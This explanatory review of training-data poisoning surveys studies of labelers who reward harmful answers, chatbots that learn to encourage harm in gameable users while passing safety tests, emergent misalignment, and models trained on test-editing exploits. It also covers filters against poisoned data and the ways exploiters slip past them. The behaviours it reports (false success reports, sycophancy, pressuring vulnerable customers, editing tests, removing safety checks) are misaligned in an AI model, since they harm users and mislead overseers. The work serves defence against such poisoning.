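In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the share of bad demonstrations seemed to matter more than their number. The honest demonstrations solved the same kind of puzzle that the exploits cheated on, so each one was a direct alternative to cheating. *PoisonBench* (2024) also reports a strong relationship with the share of bad comparisons. As that share rose from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of how often the model showed the planted behavior increased roughly linearly. But the number of bad comparisons rose with the share, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

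Other work suggests that preference training can be hard to mislead. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on how many false comparisons it takes to impose a particular policy. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), this analysis implies that someone who can only add comparisons to an existing dataset may need many of them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts this with later work that reverses a small, carefully selected set of existing labels.

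Part of the difference arises because reversing a label moves a vote from one side to the other. If honest fixes win 600 of 1,000 comparisons, an exploiter needs 201 new votes to overturn the result but only 101 reversals. Replacing an honest labeler with a dishonest one has the same double effect as a reversal.

A model can also learn a bad preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for direct preference optimization favored a bad answer. The trained models preferred the bad answer in nearly all of those comparisons, but this had limited effect on what they wrote. The paper suggests this is because the method trains a model to prefer one answer over another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely.

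A few votes can most easily change a ranking when the contest is close. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can ask a question, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing a very small number of these votes could change the order at the top. The votes came from real people, and the ranking could be this fragile even if all of them voted honestly.

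## Can a model look sound on average and still carry the minority's behavior?

It can, if the prompt contains a cue to when the minority's behavior will be rewarded. In one simulation, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it and sound advice to everyone else, and its scores on standard safety tests did not change. Other models passed ordinary tests after training on poisoned recipes or insecure code, then misbehaved when a question resembled that part of the data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users and AI-written examples, and the few results with human-written data show much weaker effects.

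### One policy, two kinds of user

When training pools everyone's judgments, the majority's usually outweigh those of a small minority of labelers. But the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and a prompt often reveals something about the person who wrote it.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable. They give a harmful answer a reward of 1 and a sound answer 0, while everyone else does the reverse. The model starts out giving harmful answers 1% of the time, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. If the model can't tell users apart, a harmful answer earns 0.02 on average and a sound one 0.98, so training divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 15,000. If it can tell them apart, training acts on each group separately. Harmful answers then practically disappear for the other 98% of users but rise from 1% to more than 99% for the gameable ones.

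Averaged over all users, the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 2%. A test set with no gameable users would show an improvement. A random sample of 100 real conversations would probably include at least one harmful answer, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a stray error.

Real cues are less reliable than this. If 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others mention being lonely, then out of 10,000 users, 180 gameable ones and 98 others mention it. A harmful answer to a lonely user then gets a higher average reward than a sound one, and its frequency rises from 1% to about 16%. If 5% of the others mention being lonely, they outnumber the gameable users 490 to 180, and training suppresses the harmful answer. With a 2% minority and equal stakes, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else before targeting increases average reward. However,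 a model can combine several weak cues, and long conversations contain many.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. AI models wrote the opening situations, played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, then collected new conversations from the updated chatbot. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without requiring two answers to the same prompt.

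There were four settings, and at first every simulated user was gameable.

- In therapy-talk, users described a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and liked answers that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to go about it.
- In booking-assistance, where the booking tool failed out of sight, the chatbot learned not only to report success falsely but also to talk users out of the trip or keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.
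- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. (The researchers themselves call this setting unrealistic.)
- In political-questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although they could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's own answers. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar habits.

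The researchers then made only some of the therapy-talk users gameable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to treat the rest appropriately. The descriptions distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, which real conversations would rarely do. However, the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

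The chatbot's written reasoning did not reliably show that it was giving bad advice to win good ratings. When the researchers let a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

### Remedies that improved the scores more than the behavior

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. We should expect roughly this result if the safety examples lack the cues that identify gameable users, because a model can then fit both kinds of data at once.

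They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. One version gave it a general description of harm, and another gave it a list of principles. A third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation that scored above 2. The fourth kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoing often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

With vetoing, the chatbot in booking-assistance stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking instead. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realize that the chatbot had brought up the weather in New York to avoid an error message. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge identified and removed most of the harmful answers, but training on the remaining borderline conversations was enough to make the chatbot consistently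 harmful.

The researchers also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Training often left these scores unchanged even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users in therapy-talk were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data made some models score better than they had before training, although it had not fixed their behavior in therapy-talk. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

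General tests can also miss the effects of feedback on one topic. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who asks a chatbot to flip a coin and state either a fact or a falsehood, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it states the falsehood. The coin flip ensures that the model sometimes does so. The trained model repeated the falsehood in quite different contexts, but its scores on standard tests barely changed.

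### Would real users train a model this way?

No published experiment has repeated the 2% result with real people. Williams and colleagues judged that doing so would be expensive and, in some of these settings, possibly unethical. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid labeler who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. The exception is a labeler who chats with the model before rating it, as some developers have arranged. Ordinary users always chat with the model before rating it, and a chatbot that stores earlier conversations has even more information about them.

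Some evidence suggests that real users reward answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and moral judgments. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation, and people who ask for that kind of help may rate more generously.

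In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, but if gameable users were that rare, a cue would have to be about 300 times as common among them as among other users for targeting to be worthwhile. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading when gameable users made up less than 2% of the total, but their cues were unusually clear.

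OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's behavior tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. Users in general could notice the change, which probably helped OpenAI catch it so quickly. A change confined to a few percent of conversations could have lasted much longer.

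Current models can use signs that a person is vulnerable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, told 15 models to act as customer-service assistants and gave them a sales goal hidden from the customer. They compared customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money trouble to push the goal. In the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such pressure by about 10 percentage points more than the matching sentence did, while a customer's lack of knowledge slightly reduced it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pursued the goal. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows that they can target vulnerable people, but not that user feedback would train them to.

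### Poisoned fish recipes

Copying can also tie bad behavior to a context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The paper tests whether diluting the bad examples with good ones prevents this.

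The researchers used an AI model to write 6,000 recipes, half for fish or seafood and half for other dishes. All the fish and seafood recipes included something poisonous or dangerous, and the rest were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of these recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

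After training on 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the ordinary questions, and its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall. But 8.7% of its answers were bad when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were bad when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The paper's main text reports no bad answers to ordinary questions, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to several of them, even with 10% harmful recipes.

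Harmful recipes made up 20% of the dataset but 100% of its fish recipes, so a model that copied the data perfectly would give harmful recipes for every fish dish and for nothing else. Surprisingly, the model also gave bad answers about boredom and money, which the recipes never mentioned.

Human exploiters would rarely be so easy to separate from everyone else, because honest people usually work on the same tasks. The recipes better model a team of contractors who cheat on everything and are the only people assigned to one programming language or client.

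In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave almost no bad answers to the ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were bad when it was told to format them as Python strings. If one prompt in fifty included that instruction, the average rate of bad answers over all prompts would be under half a percent. Some bad answers appeared in this format even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

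Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general behavior and ties some behavior to particular contexts. Good examples from other contexts reverse the general shift but may leave the context-specific behavior unchanged. More training on good chat did reduce both in GPT-4o. After 10,000 examples, its rate of bad answers was near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% in the Python format. Inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behavior as acceptable during training, also left some bad behavior that appeared only with certain prompts.

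### How many bad examples does it take?

Two other teams measured how much bad data it takes to make a model misbehave on subjects the data doesn't cover. Both fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that was wrong.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found broad misbehavior once 25% of the health advice used for training was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the programming answers contained insecure code. They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it into simpler features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave. This feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when tests of the model's answers still showed no misbehavior.

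*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested code, and advice on finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% of the examples correct. The paper contradicts itself on the effect of 10% to 25% bad data, calling it insignificant in one place and reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in another. Its charts show moral behavior worsening noticeably only when more than 75% of the advice is wrong, and never for code.

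| Bad examples | Test questions | Share of bad examples needed for broad misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary | 25% |
| Code (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary | 75% |
| Finance, health and legal advice (Ouyang and colleagues) | Ordinary | More than 75% |
| Code (Ouyang and colleagues) | Ordinary | No effect up to 90% |
| Code mixed with chat (Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Ordinary | Under 0.4% of answers bad, even at 90% |
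| Code mixed with chat (Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Python format | 5% |

Some of this variation comes from the kind of good examples used. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the prompt did not show which kind of answer would follow. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, which taught the model directly how to answer ordinary questions. This is probably why even 10% chat was enough to keep ordinary answers clean.

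The tests differed too. Ouyang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of zero, so a bad answer that a model would normally give 5% of the time would probably never appear. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misbehavior, a stricter definition than earlier work used, which should make their thresholds higher.

Models also vary widely in how much misbehavior they pick up from the same data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause broad misbehavior. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another, with no clear relationship to model size. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and the model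 that changed least may have done so because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Domingues and colleagues found that the eight questions most studies rely on can miss a change completely. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no bad answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the same scale. Training on wrong mathematics also produced no bad answers to the eight questions, but deception rose by 0.31. Any threshold therefore depends on which behavior researchers measure, and none of these figures is a safe limit. The figures also cover only fine-tuning. In Countdown-Code, a far smaller share of exploits was enough to make some models cheat regularly after reinforcement learning.

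### Human mistakes and deliberate cheating

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on human-written wrong answers, including vulnerable code from public projects and poor solutions to mathematics problems. After they excluded training runs that made the model incoherent, fewer than 1% of its answers showed misbehavior. Models trained on the bad datasets did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good ones, and the feature linked to dubious characters stayed mostly inactive. This is the closest evidence about human data, and it suggests that ordinary human errors don't lead to broader misbehavior the way AI-written bad advice does. But most of the errors were honest mistakes, and the researchers don't rule out a stronger effect from clearly malicious human data.

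The broad misbehavior was also easy to reverse. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code, and the misbehavior nearly disappeared within about 200 examples (120 elsewhere in the paper). Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than fine-tuning on secure code did. The tests after this repair used ordinary questions, so they would not have detected misbehavior that appears only with a coding format.

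Training on exploits seems to affect a model's other behavior less widely than training on insecure code or bad advice, but it does affect it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 AI-written programming answers that changed, skipped or hardcoded the tests, which is very close to what the programmers in the bug-fixing example did. The model showed no misbehavior on the main set of questions, but it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools, invent facts about events after its training, and remove safety checks that slowed down a task. A model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on tests through reinforcement learning also became more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

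Training models to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks may be enough to make them misbehave on unrelated ones. Domingues and colleagues cite *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) as a case where this happened. Wang and colleagues got a clean result on their main questions, but the two studies used different models, exploits and tests, any of which could explain the contrast.

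The most realistic case that Dubiński and colleagues discuss is a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let models learn to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. After the models became broadly misaligned, the researchers gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misbehavior disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

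## Does it work better to remove suspect examples or suspect people?

In the main direct comparison, which used simulated trolls, removing both suspect examples and suspect people worked best. Judging people on all their labels together identifies trolls far more reliably than judging each label alone, but removing everything a suspect supplied also discards good data. Neither approach helped when trolls were the only source of a certain kind of message. Filters have brought small gains on real users' ratings. Filters for demonstrations have caught honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate ones.

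### Why ten labels are better than one

The usual filter removes labels that a model would not have predicted. A developer takes these steps:

1. Split the labeled examples at random into a few equal parts, say five.
2. Train a model on four parts and use it to predict the labels in the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
4. Remove the examples whose recorded labels differ from the predictions, and train the final model on the rest.

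Holding examples out matters because a model can memorize its training labels, including the wrong ones. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes a refinement called confident learning, which accounts for models being more confident about some categories than others.

To judge people instead, the developer counts each person's disagreements with the same predictions and removes anyone who has too many.

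Suppose the predictions disagree with 10% of an honest person's labels and 70% of a troll's. A developer who judges each label separately loses 10% of the good labels and keeps 30% of the troll's. Now suppose everyone supplies ten labels, and the developer removes anyone with five or more disagreements. If p is the chance of each disagreement, the chance of removal is

Σ C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k from 5 to 10

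where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of ten. This comes to about 0.2% for an honest person and 95% for a troll.

Pooling each person's labels helps most when trolls are rare. If 20 of 1,000 people are trolls, judging each label separately removes 140 labels from trolls but also 980 honest ones. Judging people by their pooled labels removes 19 of the 20 trolls and about two honest people.

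The calculation assumes that an honest person's disagreements with the model are independent. This is too optimistic, because some honest people work on unusual problems that the model often gets wrong. If 30% of their labels differ from the model's, they have a 15% chance of being removed, and their data may be the hardest to replace.

### A test with simulated trolls

SafetyMix, the benchmark in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compares both kinds of filter. The task is to train a classifier that separates safe chat messages from unsafe ones. The messages are real, but the researchers simulated the users who labeled them. Each experiment had only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The ordinary trolls flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

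The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. Without any trolls, the error rate was 4%.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Remove examples | Remove people | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flipped most labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
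| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Labeled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing people was never better than removing examples. The researchers think this is because even a troll who flips 80% of labels gets the rest right, and removing the troll discards those correct labels. A filter on people also keeps every bad label from any troll it misses. The combined method removes the worst users entirely, then removes suspect examples from everyone else. Against the ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, compared with 68% for example removal alone. Nearly half of the examples it removed were good, but the classifier still improved.

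In the table's last row, every filter except perfect removal made the classifier worse. The trolls in this experiment sent difficult messages, such as insults without swear words. Honest users sent only ordinary messages, so the data contained no correctly labeled difficult ones. A model trained on this data will tend to label difficult messages "safe", as the trolls did. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the person filter found 63% of the trolls' examples without removing any honest ones, yet it had the highest error rate.

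SafetyMix doesn't show how well filters work against a small minority. The researchers varied the share of wrong labels only without a filter, and the error rate rose steadily to about 50% when half of the labels were wrong. They also ran the filters on data without trolls, where removing examples raised the error rate from 4% to 5% and removing people raised it to 6%. If a developer has very few trolls, filtering might therefore raise the error rate more than the trolls would.

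### Filters on real people's labels

The same researchers tested a person-based score on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 527 user messages, and the filter had to find the poor ones. It did better when each message's score also reflected the same user's other messages. But the scores came from a safety classifier trained on outside data, so the test avoided the problem of a filter learning from trolls.

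In a follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on most of 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. It was 80.7% accurate on answers that three crowdworkers had judged the same way. Removing users who disagreed too often with held-out predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on a smaller set of crowdworker ratings instead gave 88.8%, and using both gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which probably favored the model trained on their ratings. Even so, better labels seem to have helped much more than the filter did.

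Xu and colleagues found that in hostile conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked, compared with 36% of those that users had marked off topic. Removing everyone who was rude to the bot would therefore discard many useful ratings.

Known spammers can be hard to recognize from their labels alone. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found only two datasets, of 22 considered, that still included responses from people already identified as spammers. One had 19 spammers among 123 people who rated the safety of conversations, and the other had 40 among 207 people who answered a survey. The researchers scored everyone with three standard methods and removed the lowest scorers. In the safety dataset, two of the methods helped slightly if they removed only the lowest-scoring few percent. In the survey, no method sorted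 people more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

Most of the spammers gave about the same mix of answers as honest people. The recognizable ones gave nearly the same answer every time, but a filter based on agreement can miss them, because always choosing the most popular answer produces high agreement. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of people, the average ratings generally moved further from the honest group's.

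*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used a filter of this kind on Mechanical Turk workers who labeled Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. The researchers rejected workers who agreed with the majority of their colleagues less than 25% of the time. Most of the posts took neither side, so a worker who clicked "neither" every time would presumably have passed.

Removing people can also change the majority's judgments. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent labelers from existing data, the majority's judgment of whether an answer was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show which judgments were right. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose not to filter its workers by agreement when it collected preference data in 2022, though it banned a few for very poor work. It hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would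 make up for the lack of checking.

Example filters also miss many real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 pages from a collection of documents sorted by type and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning put the error rate at 2% to 6%. Flagging every disagreement between label and prediction caught 24% to 38% of the bad labels, but roughly half or more of the flagged pages were labeled correctly. The 70% in the ten-label example is therefore optimistic for errors like these. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a newer method tested on images beat confident learning in every run where the errors favored particular wrong labels, as an exploiter's errors would.

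### Filters for demonstrations

A demonstration has many steps, so a filter can judge it as a whole even without knowing who recorded it. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, collected 1,200 robot demonstrations from 15 people with no robotics experience. Their filter trains a cloning policy while giving each demonstration i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. In its basic form, it minimizes

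Σ w_i × (average squared error of the policy on demonstration i)

while keeping the sum of the weights near the number of demonstrations it assumes are good. A demonstration that the policy can't predict from the others adds a lot to the total, so training pushes its weight toward zero. This assumes that good demonstrations are in the majority and resemble each other.

In the tests, 20% of the demonstrations were bad. Across all five tasks, the filter missed 8 of 104 clumsy demonstrations that eventually succeeded, 15 of 104 accidental failures, and 27 of 104 deliberate failures, such as skillfully picking up a spoon and then throwing it on the table. Sojib and Begum point out that a skilled failure has a lot in common with a correct demonstration.

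Removing the accidental failures that the filter detected raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for closing a drawer, and from 23% to 52% for a harder simulated task. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for deliberate failures. The good demonstrations all came from experts, so the filter may partly have separated experts from beginners, which would not help against a skilled exploiter.

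*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) also weights each demonstration, choosing the weights that make the remaining behavior as predictable as possible. This worked on a small grid and two simple control problems, but the policy became nearly random once hostile demonstrations outnumbered correct ones. Even rare exploits might get the highest weights under this method, because they tend to be more alike than honest repairs.

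Sometimes only part of a demonstration is bad. A programmer might diagnose a bug correctly and then edit the test. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) splits recordings of a moon-landing game into two or three parts and compares each part with trusted recordings. In one experiment, a program had altered the later actions in 60% of the recordings. A policy trained on all of them had a median score of −17, while one trained after removing the bad halves scored 270. But the policy still scored 269 when the method rejected everything except the trusted recordings, so keeping the good halves added almost nothing in this experiment.

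The method also restores a rejected part of a recording if the recording's reward is close enough to a trusted recording's reward. This protects people who find a new and better way to land. If the reward were a proxy, such as a passing test, the same rule would restore the exploits.

### Tracing a failure back to its demonstrations

A developer can look for demonstrations that cause failures instead of ones that look odd. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) train a robot, let it attempt the task and score each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. They estimate how much each demonstrated action made each of the robot's actions more or less likely. They multiply these estimates by the attempt's score and add them up for each demonstration. A demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a low total. The estimates come from an influence function, which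 approximates how removing data would change the model, without retraining it.

One of their experiments resembles the problem of exploits. A robot had to put a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and the rest picked it up, and all of them succeeded. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot tried to slide it every time and always failed. After they used the failed attempts to choose which demonstrations to keep, the robot succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. A filter that favored consistent demonstrations kept too many of the sliding ones, and the robot continued to slide the bin.

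This method can therefore work even when the bad strategy is in the majority, where the two weighting methods would fail. But someone has to score the attempts by the true reward. If a passing test counted as success, the calculation would rate the demonstrations that taught the model to edit tests as worth keeping.

The exploit also has to appear in the attempts. Agia and colleagues used 25 attempts for the real robot tasks and 100 for the simulated ones. If a model cheats 2% of the time, there is a 60% chance that 25 attempts contain no cheating and a 13% chance that 100 contain none.

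Tracing is harder in large language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that the effect of one training example spreads over so many parameters that it is hard to separate from noise. The paper's method compares the model's internal activity instead.

### How exploiters can get past a filter

Exploiters can lower their chance of removal by cheating less often. In the ten-label example, there are two possible labels and the filter predicts the right one 90% of the time. Someone who flips 20% of their labels disagrees with the filter 26% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%) and has only a 9% chance of removal.

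The filter works better with more labels per person. If each person gives 100 labels and the filter removes people at 18 disagreements, it removes about 98% of these part-time trolls and 1% of honest people. But it removes only about 19% of people who flip one label in 18. That is about how often the heaviest chatbot users in the Prolific data got AI help with a submission.

Using several accounts takes away the benefit of pooling a person's labels. Suppose a troll spreads 100 labels evenly over 50 accounts, and the developer removes accounts whose two labels both disagree with the predictions. Even if the predictions disagree with 70% of the troll's labels, about half of the accounts survive. *Brexit Means Brexit* eventually accepted work only from people who had completed at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least half the time. A rule like this makes new accounts less useful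 to an exploiter, who can still work honestly until an account qualifies.

The filter may also learn from the exploiters. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, argues that numerous trolls who give consistent answers can overwhelm a filter trained on their data, but did not test this directly because it would have taken too much computation. A small minority can have the same effect in situations that few honest people reach. In the earlier example, 200 of the 300 programmers who went to a test's expected answer changed it, so a filter trained on those sessions would treat the change as normal. At that step, it would keep the 200 exploits and flag the 100 honest programmers who left the answer unchanged.

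## Can estimating each demonstrator's skill screen out exploiters?

Estimating each demonstrator's skill does not reliably screen out exploiters unless the developer also has some trusted examples of honest work. These methods pick out people who fit a common pattern, and exploiters who all use the same trick fit one very well. The methods do help when people make independent mistakes, as tests on real labelers and robot operators show. Nobody seems to have tested them on people known to be exploiters, so the evidence about exploiters comes from simulated adversaries and calculation.

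### Estimating answers and error rates together

A filter decides whether to keep or remove a person. An annotator model keeps everyone and estimates how much each person's labels are worth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard version for patient records, where they wanted individual error rates but nobody knew the true answers. For labels, the method goes like this:

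1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's labels with those answers to estimate the person's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable under the model as before. The process can still stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guess.

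The weights in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and a labeler who is right with probability p votes for A. That vote multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p). If labelers err independently, we can multiply these factors, or equivalently add their logarithms, so each vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Labeler's accuracy | Weight | What a vote for A does to the odds of A |
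|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | Multiplies them by 9 |
| 60% | 0.41 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 20% | −1.39 | Divides them by 4 |

If a labeler who is right 90% of the time votes for A and three who are right 60% of the time vote for B, A has a 73% chance of being right. If a labeler who is right only 20% of the time then votes for B as well, that chance rises to 91%. This last labeler's votes are as useful as those of someone who is right 80% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse them.

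*Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, as long as people err independently and we know their true accuracies. In practice we have to estimate the accuracies, which is risky when someone has done little work. Someone whose only two labels both matched the estimated answers would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight.

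Even so, Dawid and Skene's method usually beats a simple majority vote on real people's labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* compares the two on three datasets labeled by Mechanical Turk workers. The method reduced the error rate from 35% to 30% on the first, from 21% to 12% on the second and from 10% to 7% on the third.

### Why honest people must be better than chance

The labels alone can't show which side is telling the truth. Suppose we reverse every estimated answer and replace each accuracy p with 1 − p, so that the 90% labeler becomes a 10% labeler and the 20% labeler becomes an 80% one. The recorded labels are exactly as probable as before. With two possible answers, labelers i and j agree more often than they disagree by

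(2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The labelers who are right 90% and 60% of the time agree on 58% of answers, while those who are right 90% and 20% of the time agree on 26%. The developer can use these rates to sort labelers into camps, but not to tell which camp is right. For that, the developer has to assume that honest labelers are, on the whole, better than chance and outweigh the liars. Alternatively, in the simplest two-answer model, it is enough to know one labeler who is right more than half the time.

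Methods designed to catch adversaries need further assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) requires more than K² honest labelers when there are K possible answers, so at least five for a choice between two. It also assumes that the adversaries can't see the honest labelers' answers.

Within these limits, annotator models can work despite many saboteurs. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two methods that estimated workers' reliability statistically stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, though their results varied more between runs as saboteurs were added. By that point, a simpler weighted vote was already less accurate than an unweighted one.

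Experts who lie only some of the time are less useful than those who always lie. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a preference-learning method that gives each expert a trust value, which can be negative. When one of four simulated experts always preferred the worse option, the method gave that expert a strongly negative value and so learned from the reversed votes. When the expert did this only a quarter or half of the time, the value was near zero or slightly positive. The log-odds rule roughly predicts this, since it gives an expert who is right half the time a weight of zero.

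But exploiters don't usually lie about everything. Suppose an exploiter judges ordinary comparisons with 90% accuracy but always favors the edited test, which appears in 5% of comparisons. The exploiter is right 85.5% of the time overall and gets a weight of 1.77, thanks to accurate answers on comparisons where there was nothing to gain by lying. When an edited test appears, the exploiter's vote outweighs the combined votes of four labelers with 60% accuracy who all reject it.

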